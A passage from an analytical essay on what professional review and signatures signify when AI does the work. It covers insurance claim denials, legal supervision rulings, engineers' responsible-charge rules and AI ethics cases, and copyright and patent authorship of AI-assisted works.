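Health insurance has produced a similar dispute on a larger scale. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer system checked each request against a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. When a request did not match, a company doctor signed the refusal, often in batches and without opening the patient's file.

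At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full-time for the two months. Cigna replied that it used the system for relatively cheap tests and procedures, that the reviews came after treatment so nobody went without care, and that such simple matching was not AI. These points bear on how much harm the refusals did, but they don't show what the doctor's signature added when the computer had already found the mismatch.

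In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, patients sued in California, arguing that an algorithm had decided what was medically necessary when their insurance plans said a medical director would. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead, ruling only on whether the patients had described a valid claim, not on whether they had proved it.

Several states have since passed laws on who must make such decisions. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, passed in 2024, bars insurers from letting an AI tool refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician competent in the field must decide, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Texas went further in 2025 by banning automated systems from making such refusals even in part. An Arizona law in force since July 2026 requires a medical director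 to review each refusal individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

A law that only required a doctor to decide would change little, because Cigna's refusals already had doctors' names on them. California and Arizona try to require more by specifying what the doctor must consider or how independently they must think, though neither sets a minimum time. These laws also target refusals and leave insurers free to automate approvals. That is a sensible use of reviewers' limited time, since a wrongly approved blood test costs the insurer a little money, while a wrongly refused one may leave the patient with the bill.

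### Testing the tool instead of the item

The American Bar Association, the main US lawyers' organisation, applied lawyers' existing duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which is advisory. The opinion says that lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their tools can and cannot do, and that how much they must verify depends on the tool and the task. Before submitting AI-drafted material to a court, they must review it, including the analysis and citations, and correct any errors.

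The opinion allows much less review for some other work. A lawyer using an AI tool to summarise a large set of contracts need not read them all if the lawyer has tested the tool on a smaller set, compared its summaries with the contracts and found them accurate. In effect, a level 3 check of a sample can support relying on summaries of contracts that the lawyer never opens. This fits the professional-judgement view only if the judgement can be about the tool. That seems reasonable for routine contracts, but it gives little protection against errors in the summary of a contract unlike any in the sample.

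The two halves of the opinion are consistent because different people rely on the work in each case. A lawyer who uses a summary knows how it was produced and can go back to the contract if something looks wrong, whereas a judge reading a brief knows only that a lawyer has signed it.

### Supervising the work or conducting it

English courts have recently considered whose work it is when an unqualified person does it under a lawyer's supervision. Under the Legal Services Act 2007, it is a crime to conduct litigation without authorisation. In *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, the head of commercial litigation at a law firm had signed a claim for unpaid fees without holding a solicitor's practising certificate. The High Court held in September 2025 that such a person could support a solicitor in conducting litigation but could not conduct it, even under supervision. According to Foot Anstey's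 *The Mazur judgment*, this raised the alarming prospect that routine delegation in law firms was criminal.

The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling on 31 March 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Of Appeal Confirms Unauthorised Individuals Can Lawfully Perform Tasks That Amount* (2026) explains that the judges read "conduct of litigation" in the statute as the tasks, and "carry on" as directing, controlling and being responsible for them. An unqualified employee may therefore do the tasks while the solicitor carries on the litigation. Civil Litigation Brief's *Mazur Matters 58* (2026) quotes Lady Justice Andrews's test, which is whether the employee is "in truth acting on behalf of the authorised individual". Coupland (2026) writes in *Mazur* that there will be no further appeal.

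The solicitor must supervise properly, but how closely depends on the circumstances. Some steps need approval in advance, while routine ones need less control. The court left the details to regulators, and in June the Solicitors Regulation Authority published new guidance. A solicitor can direct a case either by giving instructions or by setting up a process that escalates anything unusual, according to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*. In one example of acceptable supervision, a solicitor oversees personal injury work through structured workflows, regular meetings and quality checks. In an unacceptable example, a solicitor with their own caseload reviews the work of ten paralegals only every few months. Under the Authority's *Effective supervision guidance*, supervisors should have some knowledge of each matter, monitor a meaningful sample of the work,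 or both.

The rule in Mazur is noticeably looser than the rule in Bock. In England, a well-designed process with good escalation, which is roughly what Pressler said it had, can make the work the solicitor's own. But Mazur concerns who is running the case, while Bock concerns what a debtor may infer from a signature. An English solicitor could therefore satisfy the rule in Mazur and still mislead somebody about how closely they had looked at the claim.

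The looser rule also assumes that the person doing the work can recognise an unusual case. A paralegal who finds a strange clause can stop and ask. If an AI system does the drafting, the solicitor relies on it to flag anything unusual, and if it misses something, nobody has exercised judgement. The new guidance lets firms use AI to support supervision as long as an authorised person remains accountable for the process and the work.

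Akber Datoo, who co-chairs the Law Society's technology and law committee, doubts that accountability is enough. He asks whether a solicitor is conducting the litigation or merely taking the blame for it if an AI system picks the next step, drafts the claim and triggers the filing with only nominal review from the solicitor. The Act does not specify when a tool starts to conduct litigation, and Mazur, which concerned human employees, did not settle the question.

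### What the view requires, and whether to time it

Levels 0 and 1 do not satisfy this view. Level 2 usually doesn't either, because McNulty required an inquiry as well as a careful reading, and rereading Bock's complaint would not have shown who owned the debt. Level 3 comes closest, with two adjustments. The professional can leave much of the checking to others but must personally judge whether the result justifies signing. They must also judge the decision as well as the document, since a lawyer could confirm every figure in a complaint without asking whether the client should be suing. Level 4 is more than the view requires, because the courts accepted first drafts written by software. Engineers face a stricter rule and must have directed the design they seal.

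Time is a tempting test because computers record it automatically and reviewers find it hard to dispute. It works well for ruling out a claimed review, since any steps that could not have fitted into the recorded time did not happen then. If opening the card agreement and the transfer document and finding the relevant clauses takes five minutes per complaint, doing so for 673 complaints would take 56 hours, or a full day's work for seven lawyers. Gulko's skill or experience could make up for a lack of time only if someone else had done the checking and told him the results.

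However, review time alone proves very little about judgement. A file can stay open for half an hour while the reviewer is at lunch, and a specialist who has worked on a case for months may need only a few seconds to approve the final version. Reviewers could also meet a fixed minimum without thinking, by leaving each file on the screen until the time was up. A note of what the reviewer looked at and why they approved it would be better evidence, preferably if it was specific enough that it would not fit the other 672 cases equally well.

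## The view that the reviewer must have directed the work

Engineers in the United States seal a design by stamping it with their name and licence number. Before they do, they are supposed to have directed the work as it took shape, which is level 4. Even a thorough check of the finished design may not be enough, whereas the lawyer who spent four seconds on a complaint could have met his duty by checking it properly.

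The argument for this rule is that the most dangerous errors often lie in early choices that a finished drawing does not show. Suppose a drawing has a square concrete footing, two metres on each side, under a column that carries 80 tonnes. Each of the four square metres of soil under the footing has to bear 20 tonnes. If the designer assumed that the soil could safely bear that much, anyone who checks the arithmetic will find it correct. But the designer may have tested the soil only at the firm end of the site. If the soil under this column can bear just 10 tonnes per square metre, the footing needs twice the area. The mistake was in choosing where to test the soil, and an engineer who directed the design would have made that choice or known who did.

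A finished drawing also doesn't show the options that the designer rejected. Changing the basic concept at that stage may mean redoing most of the work, so a late reviewer has a reason to correct only the details.

The argument shows only that someone who reviews the work afterwards may not know what to ask, or may not be able to get the answer. A determined reviewer could still ask for the soil tests, so checking afterwards might work.

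### What responsible charge requires

US licensing rules call the required role "responsible charge." The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the state licensing boards, defines it in a model law as direct control and personal supervision of engineering work.

*Responsible Charge* (2017, revised 2019), a position statement by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), requires the engineer to take an active part "from conception to completion". The engineer must make the engineering decisions or have authority over the people who do. NSPE does not count reviewing documents after somebody has prepared them, without involvement in the design.

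The statement is not law, and state rules differ. Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge* lists what an engineer in charge substantially does, including choosing the method, setting up quality controls, talking to clients, reviewing designs and correcting errors. Someone who didn't see the work until the drawings were finished could still review them and correct errors, but would not have chosen the method.

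### The ban on plan stamping

Responsible charge grew out of the profession's opposition to plan stamping, which means sealing plans without having been in charge of the work. NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, a panel of engineers that gives opinions on real and hypothetical cases, has addressed plan stamping since 1964. Its opinions are guidance, and only the state licensing boards can discipline an engineer.

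NSPE case 64-7, *Signature of Responsible Engineer on Plans*, concerns an assistant engineer at a state health department who reviewed plans for water and sewage works. When his superior was away, he approved plans the superior had never seen and signed the superior's name. The ethics board called this unethical because a signature should show who took responsibility for the decision. It did not object to a superior signing subordinates' work that he knew and had checked.

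The chief engineer in case 86-2, NSPE's *Signing and Sealing Plans Not Prepared by Engineer*, helped to set the concept and requirements for each project, followed its progress and answered technical questions. But his firm had too many projects for him to check every design in detail, so he relied on the people he had hired. The ethics board found that he should not seal plans he had neither prepared nor checked in detail, even though he had directed the work from the start.

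Many engineers thought this ruling conflicted with normal practice. NSPE's ethics board softened it in case 90-6, about computer-aided design, by letting an engineer seal other people's plans after reviewing them "in some detail", as long as the engineer also directed and controlled the work. The board wrote that its code must not set an "impossible or idealistic standard".

In Case 20-02, NSPE's ethics board concluded that it would be unethical for an engineer to seal drawings he had checked for a design he had not directed. A public agency's staff decided how to repair each stretch of its underground pipes and hired an outside firm to draw the plans. The firm's engineer was qualified to design such repairs, but the agency had not given the firm the data on the pipes' condition. He could therefore confirm that the drawings followed the agency's instructions, but not that the instructions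 suited the pipes.

Among the cases, this is the best example of an early choice that the drawings did not show. But the engineer lacked both information and control, and the board relied on both facts. With the data, he could have checked each repair independently, at level 3, and the case does not settle whether that would have been enough.

Outsiders may also find it hard to tell who directed the work. In NSPE's *Equipment Design Certification* (case 20-06, 2021), a building manager saw that a state filing for new equipment named an engineer she had never come across. His firm specialised in electrical work, but the equipment also had mechanical and structural parts. It looked like plan stamping, but the ethics board did not know enough about his role to decide, and told her to ask him and the manufacturer. The ethics board also noted that some states let engineers seal documents they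 have "critically examined and evaluated", so not every licensing board requires the engineer to have directed the work from the start.

### One engineer, two documents

Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, is the NSPE ethics board's first detailed opinion on modern AI tools (NSPE, 2025). In it, an environmental engineer whose mentor had recently retired used AI on two jobs for the same client.

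The first job was a report on a chemical contaminating groundwater. The engineer gathered the client's information, had an AI system draft the report and refined the draft with a few prompts. They then compared key facts with journal articles, searched for copied phrases, made small changes to the wording and sealed the draft.

The other job was to design changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The engineer gave the client's information to an AI drafting tool they had never used, looked over the plans quickly and adjusted some elements to suit the site. The client found that the plans had mismatched dimensions and left out safety features that local regulations required.

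The ethics board held that the report had remained under the engineer's direction and control, but criticised the engineer for putting the client's confidential information into an open AI tool without permission and for leaving out citations. It found that using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself, but that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge of them. The board compared the tool to an engineering intern and said the engineer should have set guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenged the tool's output and made sure they understood it.

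### Whether the two rulings fit together

The ruling on the report is hard to reconcile with NSPE's own definition. The board based it on the engineer's thorough review of the text, cross-checking of key facts and changes to the wording, all of which came after the AI system had produced a draft. The engineer had earlier gathered the information and refined the draft with prompts, but the board did not rely on that. The engineer had also supplied the information for the plans and changed them to suit the site. The main difference between the report and the plans was how well the engineer checked them.

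If the engineer had checked the plans as carefully as the report, the board's reasoning on the report would imply that the plans were under the engineer's direction and control. The plans probably still would not have met the definition, because the engineer had only reviewed and adjusted a design that the tool had already made.

One way to reconcile the rulings is to apply the definition only to engineering decisions, since a description of how a chemical is made and used contains few of them. The engineer had been observing the site for over a year, and the client remarked that the report seemed to have two authors, with a polished introduction and a rougher analysis of the groundwater data. Perhaps the engineer wrote that analysis and left mainly the background to the AI system. That would make sense, because a factual summary is easier to check afterwards than a design. However, the board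 did not give this as its reason.

The case also does little to show that checking afterwards cannot work. The client found the errors by looking at the finished plans, so the engineer could have found them that way too.

The board's opinion gives conflicting answers on whether the engineer should have told the client about the AI. In the discussion, the board wrote that AI had shaped both documents enough to warrant disclosure under the code's rule on giving credit. In the conclusion, it treated AI like other design software and found no duty to disclose its use unless the contract required it, but advised engineers to consider telling clients when AI plays a significant role. The comparison with other software is reasonable for routine drafting but less convincing for these plans, because a client who knew how they had been made would have had good reason to examine them more closely.

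### Being able to do it without AI

North Carolina's licensing board has turned responsible charge into a more practical test. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, approved in July 2025, require an engineer who uses AI to keep direct control, oversee all input data and be able to reproduce the output independently of any AI program.

The engineer should give the AI system only data they have verified as accurate and complete. They should be able to change or reject the work while it is in progress and at the end, and to answer questions about the engineering decisions. They should also keep detailed records, including calculations, inputs and outputs, to show that they were in charge.

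The guidelines build on a state rule that bars engineers from sealing work unless they were in responsible charge of it. Tripp (2024) explains in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge* that until May 2024, engineers in the state could be in responsible charge only of their own employees' work. The amended rule drops that limit.

An engineer could spend all day giving an AI system detailed instructions and still not understand why its design works. The reproducibility test addresses this gap, because someone who could reach the same result another way probably does understand the design. The test requires only the ability to reproduce the work, so an engineer who uses AI to size 200 drainage pipes must know how to size them but does not have to redo all 200.

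### What other boards require

The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors is less demanding. Its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI like any other software tool. Under the opinion, engineers should review the output for completeness, accuracy and consistency with accepted principles, and should not use AI for projects outside their competence. The board decided its existing rules were adequate and did not add a reproducibility test.

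NCEES adopted a position statement on AI at its August 2025 annual meeting, according to its *Licensure Exchange* (2025). In the statement, NCEES calls for independent checks before anyone uses AI results, and for clear records of methods, data sources and assumptions. The section on responsible charge covers overseeing and validating critical processes but does not explicitly require involvement from conception. In practice, this is closer to level 3. NCEES also urges state boards to write their own rules. When the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to engineers in January 2026, it explained that the statement was not part of Idaho law or rules. The board had seen a noticeable national increase in AI-generated plans and technical analyses, according to its *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026).

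PEGNL, the engineering regulator in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, published more detailed guidance in May 2026. Its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) requires engineers to test AI tools on problems with known answers, verify outputs independently and keep records that others can audit. Unlike the NSPE opinion, it also requires engineers to tell clients when AI materially influences the work. Engineers who ignore the guideline could face discipline.

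*Leading Through AI Risk* (ACEC Research Institute, August 2026) reports on interviews with 21 people from engineering firms, public clients, technology suppliers, insurers, regulators and other groups. All the groups agreed that engineers remain responsible for their work however they use AI. That leaves open how closely an engineer must direct the work. Zana Raybon, who runs Florida's engineering board, raised this question in *Regulation in the AI Era* (2025), asking whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" what an algorithm has produced. She did not answer directly, but warned engineers against stamping drawings without meaningful oversight.

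Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, writes in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026) that investigators handling complaints about AI-assisted work should find out whether AI was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly and with appropriate oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility. Saved prompts and drafts could help answer the questions about use and oversight by showing, for example, whether the engineer set the design loads or simply accepted the ones the AI system proposed. Investigators looking into a human team's work may have no comparable record of who suggested what.

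### The objection from ordinary software

Engineers routinely seal designs that depend on results from standard analysis software, though few of them could reproduce those results. A computer model of a building might have 10,000 joints, each able to move in three directions and rotate about three axes. To find how the building responds to a load, the software may have to solve 60,000 equations at once, which nobody does by hand. If engineers may rely on such software, it seems arbitrary to reject an AI system's output because the engineer could not reproduce it.

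North Carolina's rule partly addresses this objection because it requires the engineer to be able to reproduce the output without AI but doesn't rule out other software. If an AI system proposes a steel frame, the engineer can model it in ordinary analysis software and compare the results.

Engineers can also test a result without repeating the whole calculation. Suppose a ten-metre beam rests on a support at each end and carries 1.2 tonnes per metre. The total load is 12 tonnes, so each support must carry six. The bending effect at the middle is the load per metre times the length squared, divided by eight, which gives 15 tonne-metres. If the software gives 150, somebody has probably put a decimal point in the wrong place. A few checks like this cannot prove that a large model is right, but they can expose serious mistakes in its setup.

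The best reply is that with ordinary analysis software, the engineer typically chooses the frame, the supports and the loads, and the software calculates what follows, whereas an AI design tool may make those choices too. According to the engineers' argument, the most dangerous errors occur in those choices. An engineer who cannot solve 60,000 equations can still explain why the building needs a column in a particular place. If an AI system chose the position and the engineer cannot explain it, the engineer has lost control of the design, however simple the calculation was.

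The contrast is not perfect, because ordinary software also contains other people's choices. PEGNL notes that many engineering programs rely on assumptions and judgements that users may find hard to detect. In 1990, the NSPE ethics board warned that engineers might accept a computer's solution without fully understanding it because the system had worked well before. NSPE now wants people who develop or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. That could make the tools more trustworthy, but an engineer would still need to determine whether a tool suited a particular site.

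PEGNL's approach is to test the tool on known problems, see how its results change when the inputs change, and review the output more closely when nobody can inspect the tool's internal logic. This is more workable than requiring an engineer to reproduce every output. Taken literally, North Carolina's test would stop an engineer from using a better design that they could verify but could never have found. That engineer might still meet the state's other requirement of being able to answer questions about the engineering decisions.

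## The view that only creative contribution counts

Under some boards' rules, an engineer may seal a design produced by an AI system after checking it thoroughly enough, but the same effort earns no copyright. Someone could check every sentence of an AI-generated report against its sources (level 3) and be liable for any remaining mistake, yet have no right under US law to stop a competitor from copying the whole text. Medical journals make approval of the final version one condition of scientific authorship, but approval does not count toward copyright.

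Copyright protects expression, meaning the particular words, lines or sounds of a work, but not ideas or facts. The human authorship requirement adds that a person must have determined the expression they claim. Someone who only checks whether a sentence is right has not chosen its words. Even a valuable correction usually adds nothing that can be owned, since a checker who changes 1987 to 1978 has contributed only a fact.

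Hard work alone doesn't earn copyright. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a publisher had copied a small Kansas phone company's listings into a larger directory. The Supreme Court allowed it because copyright requires originality, regardless of the "sweat of the brow" that went into a work. A little creativity is enough, but an alphabetical list of names and numbers had none.

A strict standard is easier to defend for copyright than for liability, because a signature that creates liability burdens the signer, while a copyright restricts everyone else, usually until 70 years after the author's death. If approval were enough for copyright, people could claim far more than they could ever write. Around 2020, the lawyer Damien Riehl and the programmer Noah Rubin generated every 12-note melody that uses eight given pitches, a total of 8¹², or about 68.7 billion. They gave up whatever rights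 they had, to help songwriters accused of copying. If approval were enough, someone with other motives could have claimed all the melodies with one decision.

### Commissioning a work and making it

Courts settled much of this before AI, in disputes between people who ordered a work and people who made it. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990), a builder had given a contractor a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings. An appeals court held that the builder was not an author. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman had told programmers what her employer's software should do but wrote none of the code, and the court held that she was not an author either.

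*Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991) reached the opposite result. A man had assembled a series of maps and told a printing firm in detail how to combine them. The firm rescaled and relettered the maps without changing their substance, so he could be the author of the combined map even though he had not physically made it. People can therefore delegate the physical work and still be authors, as long as they don't delegate any creative decisions.

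The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) applies these cases to AI. It concludes that, given the technology then generally available, prompts alone did not make the user an author, because a prompt conveys an idea and the AI system determines how that idea is expressed.

### The cat with a human hand

To show the gap between a prompt and its result, the U.S. Copyright Office asked Google's Gemini for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt also listed about a dozen technical and stylistic instructions. The image had the cat and the pipe but not the requested "highly detailed wood." Gemini filled in what the prompt left open, such as the cat's breed, pose and facial expression, and gave the cat a human hand to hold the newspaper. The same prompt produced a very different cat the second time.

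Many users revise a prompt dozens or hundreds of times. The Copyright Office compared this to re-rolling dice, because the user gets more images to choose from but no more control over any one of them. The time spent revising is irrelevant under *Feist*.

Some commenters argued that accepting an output is a creative act, an idea known as authorship by adoption. They compared a user who keeps prompting until the image looks right to a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas until it does. Their best legal support is *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), in which a court suggested that an engraver startled by thunder could adopt the resulting accidental mark as their own. But the engraver made that mark by hand, unlike a user who accepts an AI output. The law professor Daniel Gervais told the Office that someone who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset does not become its author by finding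 one in a gallery.

The Office agreed that adopting an output does not alone make someone its author. Reviewers adopt a finished output when they approve it. Their approval may make them answerable for the work, but on this reasoning it can't make them its author, however carefully they reviewed it.

### When a person's own work is visible

A person can own parts of an AI-assisted work. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask-like face with roses by hand and had an AI system turn it into a realistic image called *Rose Enigma*. The U.S. Copyright Office registered only the parts of the drawing that remained visible in the image, including the outline of the mask, the position of the features and the arrangement of the stems. Kashtanova had disclaimed the realistic lips, rosebuds and lighting.

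The Office refused to register *Suryast*, which the applicant made by having a program restyle his own photograph after Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. Kashtanova had also started from her own work, but the Office probably decided the cases differently because of what each applicant claimed. Kashtanova claimed the drawing, while the other applicant claimed the restyled picture, and the program had done the restyling. The refusal did not affect the copyright in the original photograph.

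Copyright can also protect selection and arrangement. Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* combined their own text with images from the AI image generator Midjourney, which they said had taken "hundreds or thousands" of prompts. The Office first registered the whole book. When it learned how Kashtanova had made the images, it replaced the registration with a narrower one, covering only the text and how they had selected the images and arranged them with the text. Someone else could therefore reprint one of the images but not a whole page.

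Creative changes to an output also count, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*. If someone rewrites 20 paragraphs of a 50-paragraph AI draft, they own the new wording and perhaps the overall arrangement. Anyone can still copy the other 30 paragraphs, even if the reviewer checked them more carefully than the 20 they rewrote.

Writers can use AI to brainstorm or outline without weakening their claim to the work, provided they then write the text themselves. This almost reverses the engineers' priorities. An engineer who lets an AI system choose the basic concept and draws every detail by hand has probably lost responsible charge, whereas a novelist who takes a premise from one and writes every sentence owns the novel.

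Under these rules, a higher level of review on the report's scale does not necessarily mean more ownership. A poet who writes a poem, has an AI system correct the punctuation and only glances at the result, a level 1 review, still owns the poem. A company whose engineers check AI-written code at level 3 may own very little of it. Claude writes most of Anthropic's production code, and the company's US copyright may cover only what people wrote, arranged or creatively changed. Anthropic can still protect the rest by keeping it secret or by contract.

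### Thaler's machine and Allen's prompts

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in an image called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming his "Creativity Machine" as the author. He said the machine had made it autonomously. A federal court ruled against him in 2023, and an appeals court agreed in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The appeals court pointed out that many parts of the Copyright Act make sense only for human authors. For example, a copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children.

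The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, as Mills reports in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (2026). That leaves the ruling in force without endorsing it. The case does not settle how much a person must contribute, because Thaler claimed no part in making the image.

*Allen v. Perlmutter* is a harder case. Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won an art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney offered four images. He picked one, asked for variations, chose his favourite, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it. His copyright application did not mention AI, but the Copyright Office had seen the press coverage.

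The Office was willing to consider registering Allen's own changes if he disclaimed the image Midjourney had generated. He refused and sued to register the whole image. In its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Office wrote that he had "supplied ideas and approved the result", and compared him to a collector who turns down several paintings before accepting one. It argued that there was no evidence that his first 623 prompts had influenced how Midjourney handled the 624th. Allen had also declined to disclose the prompts, saying that doing so could be like explaining a magic trick, so the Office could not compare them with the image.

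Allen asked the judge to rule without a trial in August 2025, and the law professor Edward Lee filed a brief supporting him, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*. The Office made its own request in January 2026. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* lists no later development, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

The U.S. Copyright Office's brief relies heavily on how Midjourney worked in 2022. Midjourney's instructions warned that anyone who asked for a party with "no cake" would probably get a cake. In a footnote, the Office acknowledged that image models released since early 2025 let users edit a picture step by step in plain English, but said that the case did not concern those models.

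Such editing weakens the comparison with dice. If a user asks for a lamp further to the left and then a red dress, and everything else stays the same, each instruction makes a lasting change to the picture. After a hundred such instructions, much of the composition may reflect the user's decisions, though the system still determines how the red cloth folds. The conclusion about prompts will probably become outdated sooner than the rest of the Office's report, which says that better control could justify a different conclusion. The report also warns that systems that automatically rewrite users' prompts could reduce control.

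### Why not set the bar lower?

Allen mainly argues that AI is a tool like a camera, as Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* explains. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), a printing company that had copied a portrait of Oscar Wilde argued that a photograph was the product of a machine. The Supreme Court upheld the photographer's copyright because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and arranged the light.

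The comparison with photography is more awkward for the Copyright Office when the photograph is a holiday snapshot. A tourist who photographs a fountain with a phone will usually own the picture without having to explain any creative choices, while Allen, who prompted the AI 624 times, may own only his edits.

The Office replies that photographers own only what they contributed. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures* (2013), a photographer had taken a picture of a father carrying his daughter on his shoulders outside a church. The court held that the photographer's copyright did not cover the pose, the clothes or the church. The tourist would likewise own the angle and framing but not the fountain. Allen's prompts covered the subject, style, colours and composition, but the Office noted that he did not claim to have specified the number of people in the image or where the light came from.

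Defenders of AI art also point to works that depend on chance. Jackson Pollock could not predict where each drop of paint would land, and a wildlife photographer with a fixed camera does not decide when a fox walks past. The U.S. Copyright Office answered that the degree of control matters, not predictability. Pollock chose the colours and layers and moved his own body to apply them, and the photographer set the angle and exposure. This answer is convincing for a short prompt but less so for one that specifies the whole scene. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that a sufficiently detailed prompt should make its writer the author.

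The law already rewards some kinds of choosing. Kashtanova got a copyright for selecting and arranging many images, but Allen got none for choosing one. Arranging images creates a pattern that did not exist before, while choosing a single image leaves it unchanged, so the different outcomes are less arbitrary than they may seem. Allen conceded something close to this in his motion, when he wrote that selecting a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner.

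Some commenters also argued that protecting AI-generated works would encourage people to produce more of them, to the public's benefit. The Copyright Office found no case for new rights. Shira Perlmutter, its head, said in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) that protecting expression determined by a machine would undermine copyright's constitutional goals. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners and so has an interest in limiting competition from AI, welcomed the Office's position.

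The economic arguments mostly favour the Office's position. Copyright makes works more expensive for the public so that creators can recover the cost of making them, and people need little encouragement to make an image that takes ten seconds to generate. The argument for protection is stronger for an AI-assisted film that takes a team a year, but the team could already claim copyright in the script, the editing and the arrangement of scenes.

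### China and the United Kingdom

Chinese courts have been more willing to protect images made from prompts. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for Li in *Li v. Liu*. Li had made a portrait of a young woman with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Liu had used the portrait without permission to illustrate a poem online. The court held that Li had shown personal judgement by choosing and ordering the prompts, setting the parameters and adjusting them after seeing early results. It awarded him 500 yuan, about $70. A court in Changshu later protected an image of a heart reflected in water, whose maker had revised the prompts and edited the picture in Photoshop.

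Other claimants have since lost. A court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs, partly because the designer could not reproduce them or document enough creative input. In a case publicised in September 2025, the Beijing Internet Court rejected a claim over a picture of a cat pendant because the claimant had kept no record of making it and had tried to recreate the process afterwards. These decisions keep the reasoning in *Li v. Liu* but require claimants to prove what they contributed. Under that approach, Allen could have lost in Beijing too, because he kept his prompts secret.

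The United Kingdom has an unusual rule for works with no human author. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". The copyright lasts 50 years from the end of the year in which the work was made. Someone who sets up a system could therefore own the copyright in its output at level 0, while a reviewer who checks the same output at level 3 gets no copyright, because checking a work is not arranging for its creation.

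It is unclear who makes the arrangements when a user prompts a system that another company built. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), the High Court held that the programmer of a pool video game was the author of the images on the screen, and that the player had contributed nothing artistic. A user who writes a detailed prompt contributes more than the player did, but the case gives AI developers an argument for authorship. Critics also doubt that a work with no human author can be original in the sense copyright now requires. In December 2024 the government began consulting on options that included abolishing the rule.

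### Inventors and conception

Under patent law, the inventor is the person who conceived the invention. US courts define conception as forming a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention" in the inventor's mind. Building the invention or confirming that it works is called reduction to practice and does not normally make someone an inventor. Thaler lost his patent case too, when a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human being can be an inventor.

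In February 2024 the US patent office issued guidance on inventions made with AI. The office applied a test that courts use for joint inventors, which requires each person to contribute significantly to the invention and do more than explain what is already known. Giving an AI system a problem was not enough to make someone an inventor, but designing a prompt to draw out a particular solution could be. Someone who only recognised the value of an AI system's output was not necessarily an inventor. In one example, two engineers who asked an AI system to design a toy car's transaxle were not the inventors of that design, but they became inventors of a later version after experimenting with the design and changing the casing.

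The office withdrew that guidance in November 2025. The new version treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases, and keeps the joint-inventor test for cases with more than one human contributor. If one person works with an AI system, the office asks only whether that person conceived the invention in the traditional sense.

This is simpler, but it doesn't settle the hardest case. Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and the system replies with a structure and a way to make it. After reading the reply, the chemist has a complete idea of the invention. If forming the idea means originating it, the AI system formed it, but if it only means being the first human to have the idea, the chemist could have formed it by reading and understanding the output. The choice matters because a patent that names the wrong inventor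 can be invalid.

Review may therefore count for more in patent law than in copyright. Courts have accepted that in unpredictable fields such as chemistry, an invention's conception is sometimes complete only when an experiment succeeds. A chemist who tests 50 AI-suggested molecules and finds one that works has done a level 3 check, and may have a better claim to be the inventor than someone who only read the list. Checking 50 AI-written paragraphs and finding an accurate one gives the reviewer no comparable claim to that paragraph.

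### Measuring the human share

Copyright offices and courts have not agreed on how to measure how much a person contributed. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for text, based on how much easier the output is to predict once the person's input is known.

A language model gives each possible next word, or part of a word, a probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text. Taking the negative logarithm turns it into a quantity of information, so an unlikely text contains more information than a likely one. If *x* is the person's input and *y* is the output, the human contribution is

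φ = I(x; y) / I(y) = [I(y) − I(y | x)] / I(y)

Here I(y) is the information in the output when the model has not seen the input, and I(y | x) is the information that remains once it has. The difference, I(x; y), is the information the input and output share.

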